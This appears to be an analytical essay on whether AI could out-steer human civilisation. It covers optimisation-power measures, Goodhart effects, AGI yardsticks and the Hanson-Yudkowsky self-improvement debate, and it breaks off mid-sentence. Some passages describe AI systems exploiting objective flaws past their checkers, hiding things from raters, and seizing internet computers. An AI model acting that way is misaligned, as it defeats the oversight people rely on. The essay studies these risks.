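# AI systems with more optimisation power than human civilisation: the threat model and the objections

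## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Optimisation power is the ability to steer outcomes into a small set that some objective ranks highly. A chess engine that wins from almost any fair position has a lot of it, but only in chess. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo "any man, however clever". Other researchers have since argued that AI could steer the world better than human civilisation as a whole, which is a much higher bar because civilisation does a great deal that no individual could. In a September 2026 CBS News report, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, who studies AI at MIT, pictured an AI system, or a massive cluster of them, that is "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us".

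For AI safety, the comparison matters because of what it implies about mistakes in a system's objective. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI system, or many acting together, could steer outcomes better than all of humanity can.
2. The objective that people give it will differ somewhere from what they want.
3. A search stronger than all human checking will reach flaws that the checking missed.

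The conclusion is that designers should defend against their own system's search, as one defends against an attacker.

This argument is narrower than the case for an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises, from powerful AI systems becoming feasible by 2070 to humanity being permanently disempowered. He put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The three premises above support only a claim about how to engineer these systems, which someone could accept while thinking Carlsmith's estimates far too high.

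### Paying a railway company by the mile

Carlsmith gives the everyday example of a railway builder whose client pays for each mile of track, which gives the builder a reason to lay track that nobody needs. With more detail, this example can illustrate most of the terms used in the argument.

Suppose a government wants a line between two towns and pays a company by the mile to build it. The company is an *optimiser*, meaning any process that pushes outcomes up some ranking. Markets, natural selection and trained AI systems are also optimisers. The government's *true objective* is a good line between the towns, even if no official could write down what "good" means. Its *proxy objective* is the mileage. An *objective flaw* is a region of outcomes where the proxy scores high and the true objective scores low. Here, it includes every route that winds about for no reason. The company can end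 up choosing such a route without any ill will, just by comparing routes by what they pay.

Now the government hires an inspector, who refuses any route with needless curves. He will probably do well against a company that draws up five routes by hand. But if the company can survey every possible route across the hills, it will eventually find one that gets past the same inspector because each detour has a plausible excuse, such as a marsh or a stubborn landowner, even though the line is twice as long as it should be.

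A *threat model* sets out what could do the harm, what it can do, and what the defence must therefore withstand. In the railway example, the threat model might be that the company could do the harm, that it chooses the route and knows the ground better than the inspector but cannot tamper with the measuring chain, and that the contract must therefore hold up against any route the company could draw. If the company can tamper with the chain, the contract offers no protection, however well it deals with routes. Writers on AI risk also use the term more loosely, for an account of how a disaster would come about. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, for instance, treats Carlsmith's six steps as a representative threat model for AI systems that act as agents.

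### Humanity as an optimiser

Premise 1 assumes that humanity steers anything, which is not obvious, since nobody is in charge of humanity. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a closed physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and that keeps doing so when disturbed. A team of people building a house is an example. This definition avoids the problem because it does not require any one person to have the target in mind.

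Science, markets and states together meet that test for some targets. A large city has bread after both good and bad harvests, because prices draw in grain from elsewhere. Laboratories improved a smallpox vaccine, factories produced it, health ministries tracked down outbreaks, and by 1980 the disease had been eradicated, despite wars and changes of government. For other targets, these institutions work against each other, as when two states in an arms race spend their budgets cancelling each other's gains. So it is probably a mistake to treat humanity's optimisation power as a single number, because it depends a lot on the target.

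Some experiments suggest that people reason better in groups than alone. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, reviews this evidence. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had caught the error. Larger groups do not always do better, though. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. These were small groups doing puzzles, which is very different from a civilisation, but the mechanisms that AI Impacts lists do seem to apply to both (teaching takes less effort than rediscovery, specialists trade, independent errors cancel out, markets pool information). *Civilisation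 baseline* is a convenient name for the result, the combined problem-solving capacity of all people and their institutions.

*Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that organisations can do things far beyond any one person when the task splits into human-sized pieces, as designing every part of a smartphone does. The baseline is weaker on problems that one person has to hold in mind all at once, because adding a thousand more people helps much less.

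People who hold premise 1 do not all mean the same thing by it. Jakub Growiec (2026), in *On visions of a good future for humanity*, imagines one superintelligence that out-thinks entire firms, communities and societies. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, requires only AI systems that are each about as capable as a person, but so numerous that they rival humanity in population and resources. The most exact version is in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on how to make AI do what people intend. It defines an AI system as "efficient" relative to humans if the system predicts at least as well as any person or institution, and if no human can expect to think of a better strategy for the system's own goals than the one it picked. This is a very high standard, because a single expert who could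 reliably spot a better move would show that the system is not efficient.

Premise 3 may not need a search more powerful than all of human civilisation. The search only has to beat the people checking the AI system, and nobody will ever assign all eight billion people to that task. A search well below the civilisation baseline could still get past a safety team of fifty. The stronger premise adds that hiring more checkers would not fix the problem even in principle, whereas under the weaker version it might.

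Most of the objections that follow attack premise 1. Some are physical. Energy, heat and the speed of light limit how much any machine can compute, and some outcomes may be too chaotic to predict with any amount of computing. Others are practical. Experiments take time, institutions can refuse to cooperate, and the people opposing an AI system have AI as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. They compare them with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. If they are right, AI is part of the civilisation baseline, as printing is, and it makes little sense to ask whether it will overtake that baseline.

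Carlsmith raises a related worry about his own argument. An uneducated human alone in the wild would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee, so human dominance may owe more to culture, technology and organisation than to individual minds, and greater intelligence might then bring less power than it seems to. He replies that AI systems can form groups and build technology too. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute raised a different doubt when she told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Even if she is right, her point concerns when AI might reach that level, and the premise is only that it *could*.

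### Bits, mutual information and KL divergence

The usual unit for comparing two searches is the *bit*. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit of information. Learning which of eight equally likely boxes is the right one gives three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are always enough to find it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) applies the unit to steering: the smaller the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser got, the more bits it scores. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and much of the vocabulary of this debate is his. One reader objected under the essay that the measure ignores how many attempts the optimiser made. That is a fair description, and it is the reason to keep *optimisation effort*, the work that goes into improving a system, as a separate quantity. (The philosopher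 Nick Bostrom, confusingly, calls the effort "optimization power".)

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces your uncertainty about another, on average. Say a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, and a friend truthfully reports whether it is among the four on the left. The report reduces your uncertainty from three bits to two, so the report and the prize's position share one bit of information. A report on the weather would share none with the prize's position.

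*KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Someone who always opens box five is three bits away from someone who opens one of the eight boxes at random, and someone who picks evenly among the left four is one bit away. AI researchers often use KL divergence to measure how much training has changed a model's behaviour.

### Flaws that the checking misses

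Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. The standard reason, given by Maier, Maier and David (2025) in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, is that people cannot turn high-level goals into a formal objective without losing something. They add that training uses a finite and often skewed sample of the world, so a system trained on a perfectly written objective would still learn a different one. Using human ratings instead of a formula doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith notes that ratings track what people want only while the raters can follow what the system is doing, and a capable system may earn high ratings by hiding things from them.

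But "differs somewhere" is a weak claim. A contract that overpays the railway company for one yard of track differs from what the government wants, but the difference hardly matters. The argument works only if the differences include something bad that the search can reach, and premise 3 has to supply that.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* explains how this would happen, using *U* for the proxy objective and *V* for the true objective. The designer considers a set of options, finds that π₁ has the highest expected *U* among them and is also good by *V*, and concludes that a system maximising *U* will do π₁. But the system searches a larger set. If that set contains an attainable π₀ with higher expected *U* than π₁, the system picks π₀, and the designer's reasoning has not ruled out that π₀ is terrible by *V*.

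The article's example is a real proposal that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made at a conference in 2009. He suggested giving an AI the goal of compressing its sensory data better and better, which he expected to lead it to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could score higher by building devices that encrypt long runs of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and then compress to almost nothing, which would raise the AI's score without any science or art.

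Forbidding the encryption trick may not help much. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that once a penalty removes the best-scoring option, the next best is often a similar one that the penalty doesn't quite cover. If a railway contract bans sharp bends, for example, the builder will add long, gentle ones. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a more general reason to expect trouble. Even a proxy that is right on average overrates some outcomes, and a search for high scores favours those outcomes. This is related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

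All of this is conditional. It shows what happens if a bad, high-scoring option exists within reach, and leaves open how often one does.

A separate doubt is whether a trained system searches for high scores at all. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, but this doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue the score. Carlsmith describes a system that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. It may learn to find green arrows instead, in which case it will follow the arrow if someone moves it. Such a system is not looking for flaws in "reach the exit", so premise 3 does not apply to it as it stands. This is only partly reassuring, because the system now pursues something nobody chose.

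Maier and colleagues make the same doubt general. They give the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that a trained model actually optimises its stated objective, and they split its shortfall into three errors:

- *Approximation error*: the best solution may lie outside what the model can represent.
- *Estimation error*: the training data differ from the world.
- *Optimisation error*: training stops before it finds the best model available.

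None of the three can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are exactly zero, and in practice none is. They argue that this shortfall is not reassuring, because it is one more gap between intention and behaviour, and strong optimisation will widen it as it widens the others.

The first half of that is well supported but proves little, since one misclassified photograph is enough to break the assumption. The second half needs more support because premise 3 is about steering. Scattered errors can leave a gap between a model's objective and what it does, but the model isn't steering towards that gap.

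One version of the premise holds despite the doubt. Training is itself a search, and it keeps whatever behaviour scored well, even if it did so through a flaw. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and training produced a boat that drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. This can happen whether or not the system "wanted" points. But the search there was the training run, which developers can stop and inspect, so the problem is milder than that of a deployed system searching on its own.

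Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* compares the designer's task, if the premises hold, to computer security. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, but a cryptographer's design must withstand every attack an opponent could think of, and surviving all the attacks so far does not prove that it will survive the next. Unlike a code-breaker, an AI system is not an adversary if everything goes right. Yudkowsky calls that a large "if", and wants designers to ask of every objective whether there is some clever, unexpected way to get more of it. He grants that fixing every exotic flaw in a word processor would be a poor use of time, but thinks it makes sense for a space probe or a reactor, where designers cannot rely on learning from the first failure.

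## Measuring optimisation power and comparing it with humanity's (from 1965)

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) compares the machine with individual people. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

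Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, or one "megakeynes". An existing estimate put Keynes's value at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good added that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because it might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humans redundant.

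A machine could outperform any one person without outperforming people working together. Teams built the computers of 1965, so a machine somewhat better than the best engineer would have greatly helped one team without overtaking the whole industry. But Good thought it "fairly probable" that if a machine of ordinary human ability could be built, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money.

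Later writers set a higher threshold. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". An examiner can compare one person with one machine by giving both the same problem, but nobody can test humanity as a whole this way, so the comparison needs some other measure.

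### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky's measure needs two things, a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. *Measuring Optimization Power* then gives the score:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and an optimiser achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, rank at least that high, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. His earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), gives a larger example in which 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target.

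The same formula gives a crude score for humanity. Suppose all 8 billion people each draw one candidate at random from a very large pool and keep only the best one overall. That candidate will typically be about one in 8 billion, which is 33 bits. If the target is 40 bits, only about one candidate in 1.1 trillion is good enough, and humanity would need about 137 rounds, on average, to find one. Each further bit doubles the number of rounds.

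That makes humanity look very weak. A specific line of 22 letters is a target of about 103 bits, and at one guess per person per second, all 8 billion people would need thousands of times the age of the universe to hit it. But one person could do it in about five minutes if somebody told them, after each guess at a letter, whether it was right. They wouldn't repeat wrong guesses, so each letter would take 13.5 guesses on average and the whole line about 297.

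The difference is that this person keeps each correct letter. *Optimization* makes the same point about natural selection, which produced rabbits by keeping the mutations that work and building on them. Nobody will ever get a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms. Civilisation also keeps what works, for example in libraries and seed banks. When a reader objected that a car maker's results depend on the society around him, Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". So the 33-bit figure is really a head count, and it's a poor guide to what people can do together.

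Some problems do work like the random draw. A login page rejects a ten-character password in the same way whether nine characters are right or none are, so people guessing a random password by hand would get only about 33 bits a round. But most problems in engineering or politics give at least some sign of progress.

### Choosing the outcomes and the default

The score depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. If we split the worst of the eight outcomes into eight different kinds of failure, there are fifteen outcomes, and an optimiser that reaches the second best scores 2.9 bits instead of 2 for the same result. The choice of outcomes matters even more in real cases. *Optimization* compares a Toyota Corolla with all the ways of arranging its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and also with only the arrangements that make a working vehicle. The car scores far more bits in the first comparison.

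*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several proposals, uses probabilities instead of the count. It starts from a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser did nothing. The measure is minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so two bits means that this probability was one in four. Dividing the original failure into eight kinds doesn't change the measure, because their probabilities add up to that of the original.

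But someone has to supply the default. One reader of the post pointed out that the score for getting a taco depends largely on the surroundings, since tacos are much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. This reader thought that working out the right default was the entire problem. In a comment on *Optimization*, another reader asked whether building a wagon in 1850 took more or less optimisation than building a car in 1950. The car could easily score lower, because the default in 1950 already included steelworks and oil refineries.

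Humanity's optimisation power is especially awkward to measure. The default without people is a planet of forest and grassland, and compared with that, almost any village is a large achievement. An AI system's default is a world that people are already steering. Its score measures the change it makes to that world, while humanity's score measures all of the steering people do, so comparing the two scores directly would be a mistake.

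### Resources and wealth

The formula for optimisation power leaves out resources. One reader of *Optimization* noted that if nobody counts the attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky addresses this by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and he calls the result intelligence. He considers evolution stupid by that standard because it needs vastly more time and material than human engineers do, even though they can't yet build a butterfly.

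The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and he could not see how this measure distinguished them from intelligence. Knowledge raises the same problem, since someone who knows a safe's six-digit code can open it on the first try, which scores about 20 bits but takes no cleverness. More generally, what an optimiser can observe limits how much it can control. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in any one domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a person who could open only this safe would not count as intelligent.

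Humanity's score depends partly on whether we count the mines, roads and armies that people own. Counting them puts humanity far ahead at the start, for reasons that have little to do with how well it thinks now. But if we leave them out, a brilliant system on a computer with no connection to anything could outscore humanity while steering nothing. Premise 1 is about who can steer the world, so it seems right to count these resources, along with any that an AI system acquires. *Optimization* takes a similar view of the danger, noting that people wiped out by an AI system would be dead whether or not anyone thought it was "really intelligent".

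### The size of the gains

The score depends only on how outcomes rank. An optimiser that gets the best of four equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, whether that outcome is far or barely better than the others. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that this is quite limiting and casts doubt on the definition's usefulness.

One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that a measure of optimisation needs only a ranking of outcomes, because natural selection only has to push things up a ranking. But a planner has to choose between gambles. Suppose the outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best. The ranking alone doesn't determine whether the planner should prefer a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of B, or a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of A. An AI system that made long-term plans would constantly face choices like this, so how much better one outcome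 is than another probably does matter for the systems at issue here.

The post describes two ways of including them. The *share* method measures value relative to the worst outcome and calculates what fraction of the default's expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. As before, the number of bits is minus the logarithm of this fraction.

The *code-length* method comes from the researcher John Wentworth. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its value. It is based on the most efficient code for reporting outcomes with those probabilities, which gives more likely outcomes shorter messages. The length of an outcome's message in bits is a constant minus the outcome's value, so each extra unit of value shortens the message by one bit.

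Take four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 2, 4 and 10, and an optimiser that achieves the 10. The methods give these scores, in bits:

| Method | Original values | Every value multiplied by ten | An impossible outcome worth −1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Code length saved, compared with the default | 6 | 60 | 6 |

Neither of the new methods works well. Values have no natural unit, so 0, 20, 40 and 100 describe the same preferences as 0, 2, 4 and 10. A change in the code-length score from 6 to 60 would reflect only the choice of unit.

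The share method avoids this problem, but adding an impossible outcome changes its score, which shouldn't happen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that adding one can make the score as low as you like, but on these numbers the score rises towards 2, which is what the ranks alone would give. The share method also gives a very odd result for lotteries. If there is one prize and every other ticket is worthless, the prize accounts for all of the expected value, so winning it scores 0 bits.

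The post ends with the search for a good measure still open.

### One ranking for eight billion people

All of these measures start from a ranking, and humanity doesn't have one. Suppose three countries share a river and have to choose between a dam, an irrigation scheme and leaving the river alone:

- The northern country ranks them dam, irrigation, leave alone.
- The eastern country ranks them irrigation, leave alone, dam.
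- The southern country ranks them leave alone, dam, irrigation.

Two of the three countries prefer the dam to irrigation, two prefer irrigation to leaving the river alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to the dam, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the dam goes ahead, the northern country scores 1.6 bits, the southern country 0.6 and the eastern country 0. The three countries have no obvious joint score.

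Circles like this are a problem for the whole idea of optimisation. *Optimization* describes three gene variants, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, and Yudkowsky does not count the resulting churn as optimising anything. Replacing the majority vote with another method does not fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result.

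Another approach is to infer humanity's ranking from what humanity does. Hanson pointed out in a comment on the same essay that, unless something narrows down the possible preferences, an observer might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences. He thought this caused little trouble in practice, but it could cause a lot here, because an observer could conclude that humanity wanted everything that happened in the last century, including two world wars. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to require the inferred preferences to predict something in advance. They could probably predict the price of bread, but not most foreign policy.

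MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a more formal version of this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They adapt a method for working out goals from behaviour to measure how goal-directed a system is, either for one known goal or for a whole class of possible goals. Goal-directedness is different from how much a system achieves, and measuring it requires a causal model of the system, but nobody has a usable one for civilisation.

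So humanity as a whole probably has no single figure for optimisation power, but it can have one for a particular target, which may be all that premise 1 needs. Given a ranking of outcomes, such as by fewest deaths from malaria, we can compare how far up it people could get with how far up an AI system could get. We could also use the AI system's own ranking and ask whether people could have found a better way of achieving the system's goals, which is how Arbital's definition of efficiency works. This avoids combining eight billion people's preferences.

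Scoring the system and humanity separately still leaves out conflict. If people object to the system's goals, they will try to stop it. How well each side does will then depend on what the other does, so even careful separate scores can't be used to predict who would win.

### Yardsticks in use

Most writers compare AI systems with people directly instead of measuring optimisation power in bits. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is an influential example. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, describes the levels he pictures machine intelligence passing through. The human level is followed by a "crossover", where the system does most of the work of improving itself, then by the level at which a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and then by "strong superintelligence". Bostrom models the speed of improvement as effort divided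 by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve.

To pass the civilisation level, a system would have to match what people and their institutions can do together. Good's machine might not pass, since it only has to beat individuals, and a system that matched civilisation only in physics would not pass either. "As capable as" could mean matching humanity at every task, or it could allow strength in one area to make up for weakness in another. The comparison also depends on whether people may use their own AI tools, because if they may, the baseline rises as AI improves.

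In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Richard Ngo (2023) offers something closer to a test. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals or reviewing scientific papers. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs.

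He then extends this to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*, and Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Such a system would have to outdo what humanity could achieve on a task if everyone worked only on that task for a year. Humanity has never put that much effort into anything, so a system could outperform all the world's mathematicians at mathematics and still not qualify.

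Having more people helps much less with a proof that one person has to hold in mind all at once. On such a proof, a system that beat the best mathematician would be most of the way to outperforming humanity.

The test is also surprisingly easy in one respect, because it compares what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time, as Ngo confirms in the comments. A system that needed twenty years to beat one year of humanity's work would pass, but people would have twenty years to notice what it was doing. Ngo also doesn't specify how many copies of the system may run, although he expects that a system able to do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

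Readers found other gaps. One noted that the physicist Edward Witten needed only a second to answer string theory questions that were far beyond the AI of the time, because he had spent years building up the intuitions. Ngo replied that questions from one expert's specialty are not a fair comparison. Another pointed out that people take more than a year to become surgeons, so a system might pass every one-year test and still be unable to learn a new profession. This gap seems more serious, because to out-steer humanity, an AI system would probably have to learn things that nobody has written down.

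Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, looks at output instead. He defines "Bostromian superintelligence" as AI that could advance technology by a century in a year if given independent control of resources like labs and factories. If someone invented it in 2030, technology by 2031 would feel typical of 2130. Hanson's question about wealth doesn't arise, because the definition assumes the system already has these resources. Nobody could check the result exactly, because nobody would see what technology in 2130 would have been like without the system.

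It's hard to say whether this bar is higher than Ngo's. A system could reach it while being very bad at diplomacy, as long as it was good enough at technology, whereas Ngo's test covers most cognitive tasks. But Alexander's system has to do about a hundred times as much in a year as civilisation would otherwise have done.

Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that Bostromian superintelligence will follow within two years of that, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. The first forecast draws partly on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The graph tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. These are tasks for one person at a time, so the graph is much weaker evidence about AI outdoing civilisation.

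He also raises an objection to his own yardstick. New technology normally comes from many people tinkering with the previous generation. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a century's worth of generations into one year. He answers that the pace of technology has already risen by many orders of magnitude, since people discovered more in the year from 2025 to 2026 than in the century from 4100 BC to 4000 BC. This is good evidence that the pace can rise enormously, but weaker evidence that the next rise could happen within a few decades, because this one took about six thousand years.

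Max Tegmark's description of AI that is smarter than all 8 billion people together is the loosest of these standards. "Smarter" could mean almost any of the measures above. He told CBS News in September 2026 that such a system "would certainly count" as superintelligence, which leaves open whether less capable systems would count too. He also allows for a massive cluster of AIs, while Bostrom's civilisation level applies to a single system.

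The same report quotes a definition from a petition against superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit: AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone together. In the first case, a system could meet the definition by beating the best person at every task, which is close to what Good described in 1965. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CBS News that AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively, and gave multitasking as an example of something people still do better. Multitasking is a skill of individual people, so if he is right, even the system Good described is still some way off.

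## Whether AI could outgrow the rest of the world (from 2008)

The usual argument is that people will build an AI much weaker than human civilisation, which will then grow faster than everything around it. Few people expect a laboratory to build a system with more optimisation power than humanity in a single step. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this argument in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

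### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to keep its main improvements secret and use each generation of tools to build the next. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to make better tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history had a large and lasting effect on how fast the world economy grows.

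The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

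Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Hanson also listed more than a dozen factors that affect how large a lead the winner of a race to innovate gets. Leads tend to be larger when early wins help with later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be smaller when rivals can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. He thought copying had become much easier over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced far less lopsided results.

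Yudkowsky agreed with the list. His main addition was "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this did a lot to explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse may save an engineer an hour a day, but it doesn't change the brain that does the inventing. An AI that improved its own methods of thinking would be changing the system that does the inventing.

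He also expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart did, because projects with different values that are competing for one enormous prize have less reason to help each other. An AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do. He was still unpersuaded in 2014, when he wrote that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" (quoted in Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*).

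Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that leave the thinker unchanged, but much weaker evidence about tools that think. Hanson's point about small insights doesn't depend on Engelbart, though, because a self-improving AI would still have to get those insights from somewhere. A project could do without the large community only if its own AI systems could supply the insights that used to come from that community.

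### Returns to reinvested thinking

Neither side had a number for any of this. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report reprinted at the end of his book with Hanson, tries to identify which number matters. He calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking you get back when you spend some thinking on building a better thinker.

When each improvement leads to another, the process behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that an improvement of 10 points leads to one half as large, and so on. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so forth, and they never add up to more than 20. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the one before, the twenty-fifth gain after the first is about 108 points, and the gains keep growing until something changes this multiplier. A multiplier slightly below 1 therefore leads to a very different outcome from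 one slightly above 1, though an observer might find the two hard to tell apart in the early rounds.

Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of human brains, the history of chess programs and Moore's law, the trend of computer chips holding more and more transistors. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years even though brains use a lot of energy, which suggests that extra thinking stayed useful and is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns to having a better brain. But it doesn't show how hard it is for a brain to *design* a better one, which no brain had tried to do. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter, and wanted each side to write down its curve for the returns so that people could check it against history.

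### Bostrom's growth equation

A year later Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the question its best-known form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain costs, so the equation is true by definition. Everything depends on what goes into it.

Suppose that outsiders put a fixed effort *c* into improving a system, and that the system adds an effort of its own, *kI*, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. With recalcitrance *R*, the equation becomes:

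d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *kI*) ÷ *R*

The system starts to do most of the work when *kI* exceeds *c*, so the crossover is at *I* = *c*/*k*. If the outsiders are 1,000 engineers and the system does the work of ten engineers for each unit of intelligence, the crossover is at 100 units. The total effort there equals that of 2,000 engineers, only twice what the outsiders provide alone, so the crossover itself need not be dramatic.

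What happens well past it depends on recalcitrance. By then *c* is small enough to ignore, and there are three simple cases:

- If *R* is constant, *I* grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth.
- If *R* is proportional to *I*, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and *I* grows by the same amount each year.
- If *R* is proportional to *I*², growth slows down as *I* rises, and *I* increases with the square root of time.

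The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, for a system that would double its intelligence in a year at its present rate.

| Recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| Proportional to *I* | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Proportional to *I*² | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The three systems look fairly similar after a year. If recalcitrance were instead inversely proportional to intelligence, the formula would reach infinity after exactly one year, which means only that the assumption would have to fail before then.

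Exponential growth isn't enough to outgrow everyone else. The world economy has also grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and no firm has taken it over. Holding *c* fixed also seems unrealistic. If the system's improvements leak out and raise the outsiders' effort to *c* + *mI*, the crossover moves to *c*/(*k* − *m*). In the example, if each unit of intelligence also makes the outsiders as productive as five extra engineers would, the crossover moves from 100 units to 200. If *m* is as large as *k*, the crossover never comes, even though the system improves faster than it would have without the leaks. This is more or less Hanson's position in Bostrom's notation.

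Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall or hold steady once AI reached about the human level. For example, finding a single missing insight might make everything else work, or a project might buy more hardware. He also expected effort to rise, first because success would attract money and people, and then because the system would help improve itself. According to the summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, he thought going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades or centuries.

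### Whether improvement gets harder

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the same equation to argue against an explosion. He assumes that effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, so the growth of intelligence settles at a constant rate, as in the second row of the table. One reason to expect recalcitrance to rise is that a system may find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one.

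He adds that Bostrom does not mention the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence, but this seems too strong. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected steeply diminishing returns from public health and diet, and eventually diminishing returns from computer emulations of human brains. For AI, he mostly discussed reasons recalcitrance might be low.

Benthall's second argument is about prediction, which any intelligent system has to be good at. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with some expectations, called a prior, and updates them on data. It has four ways to improve:

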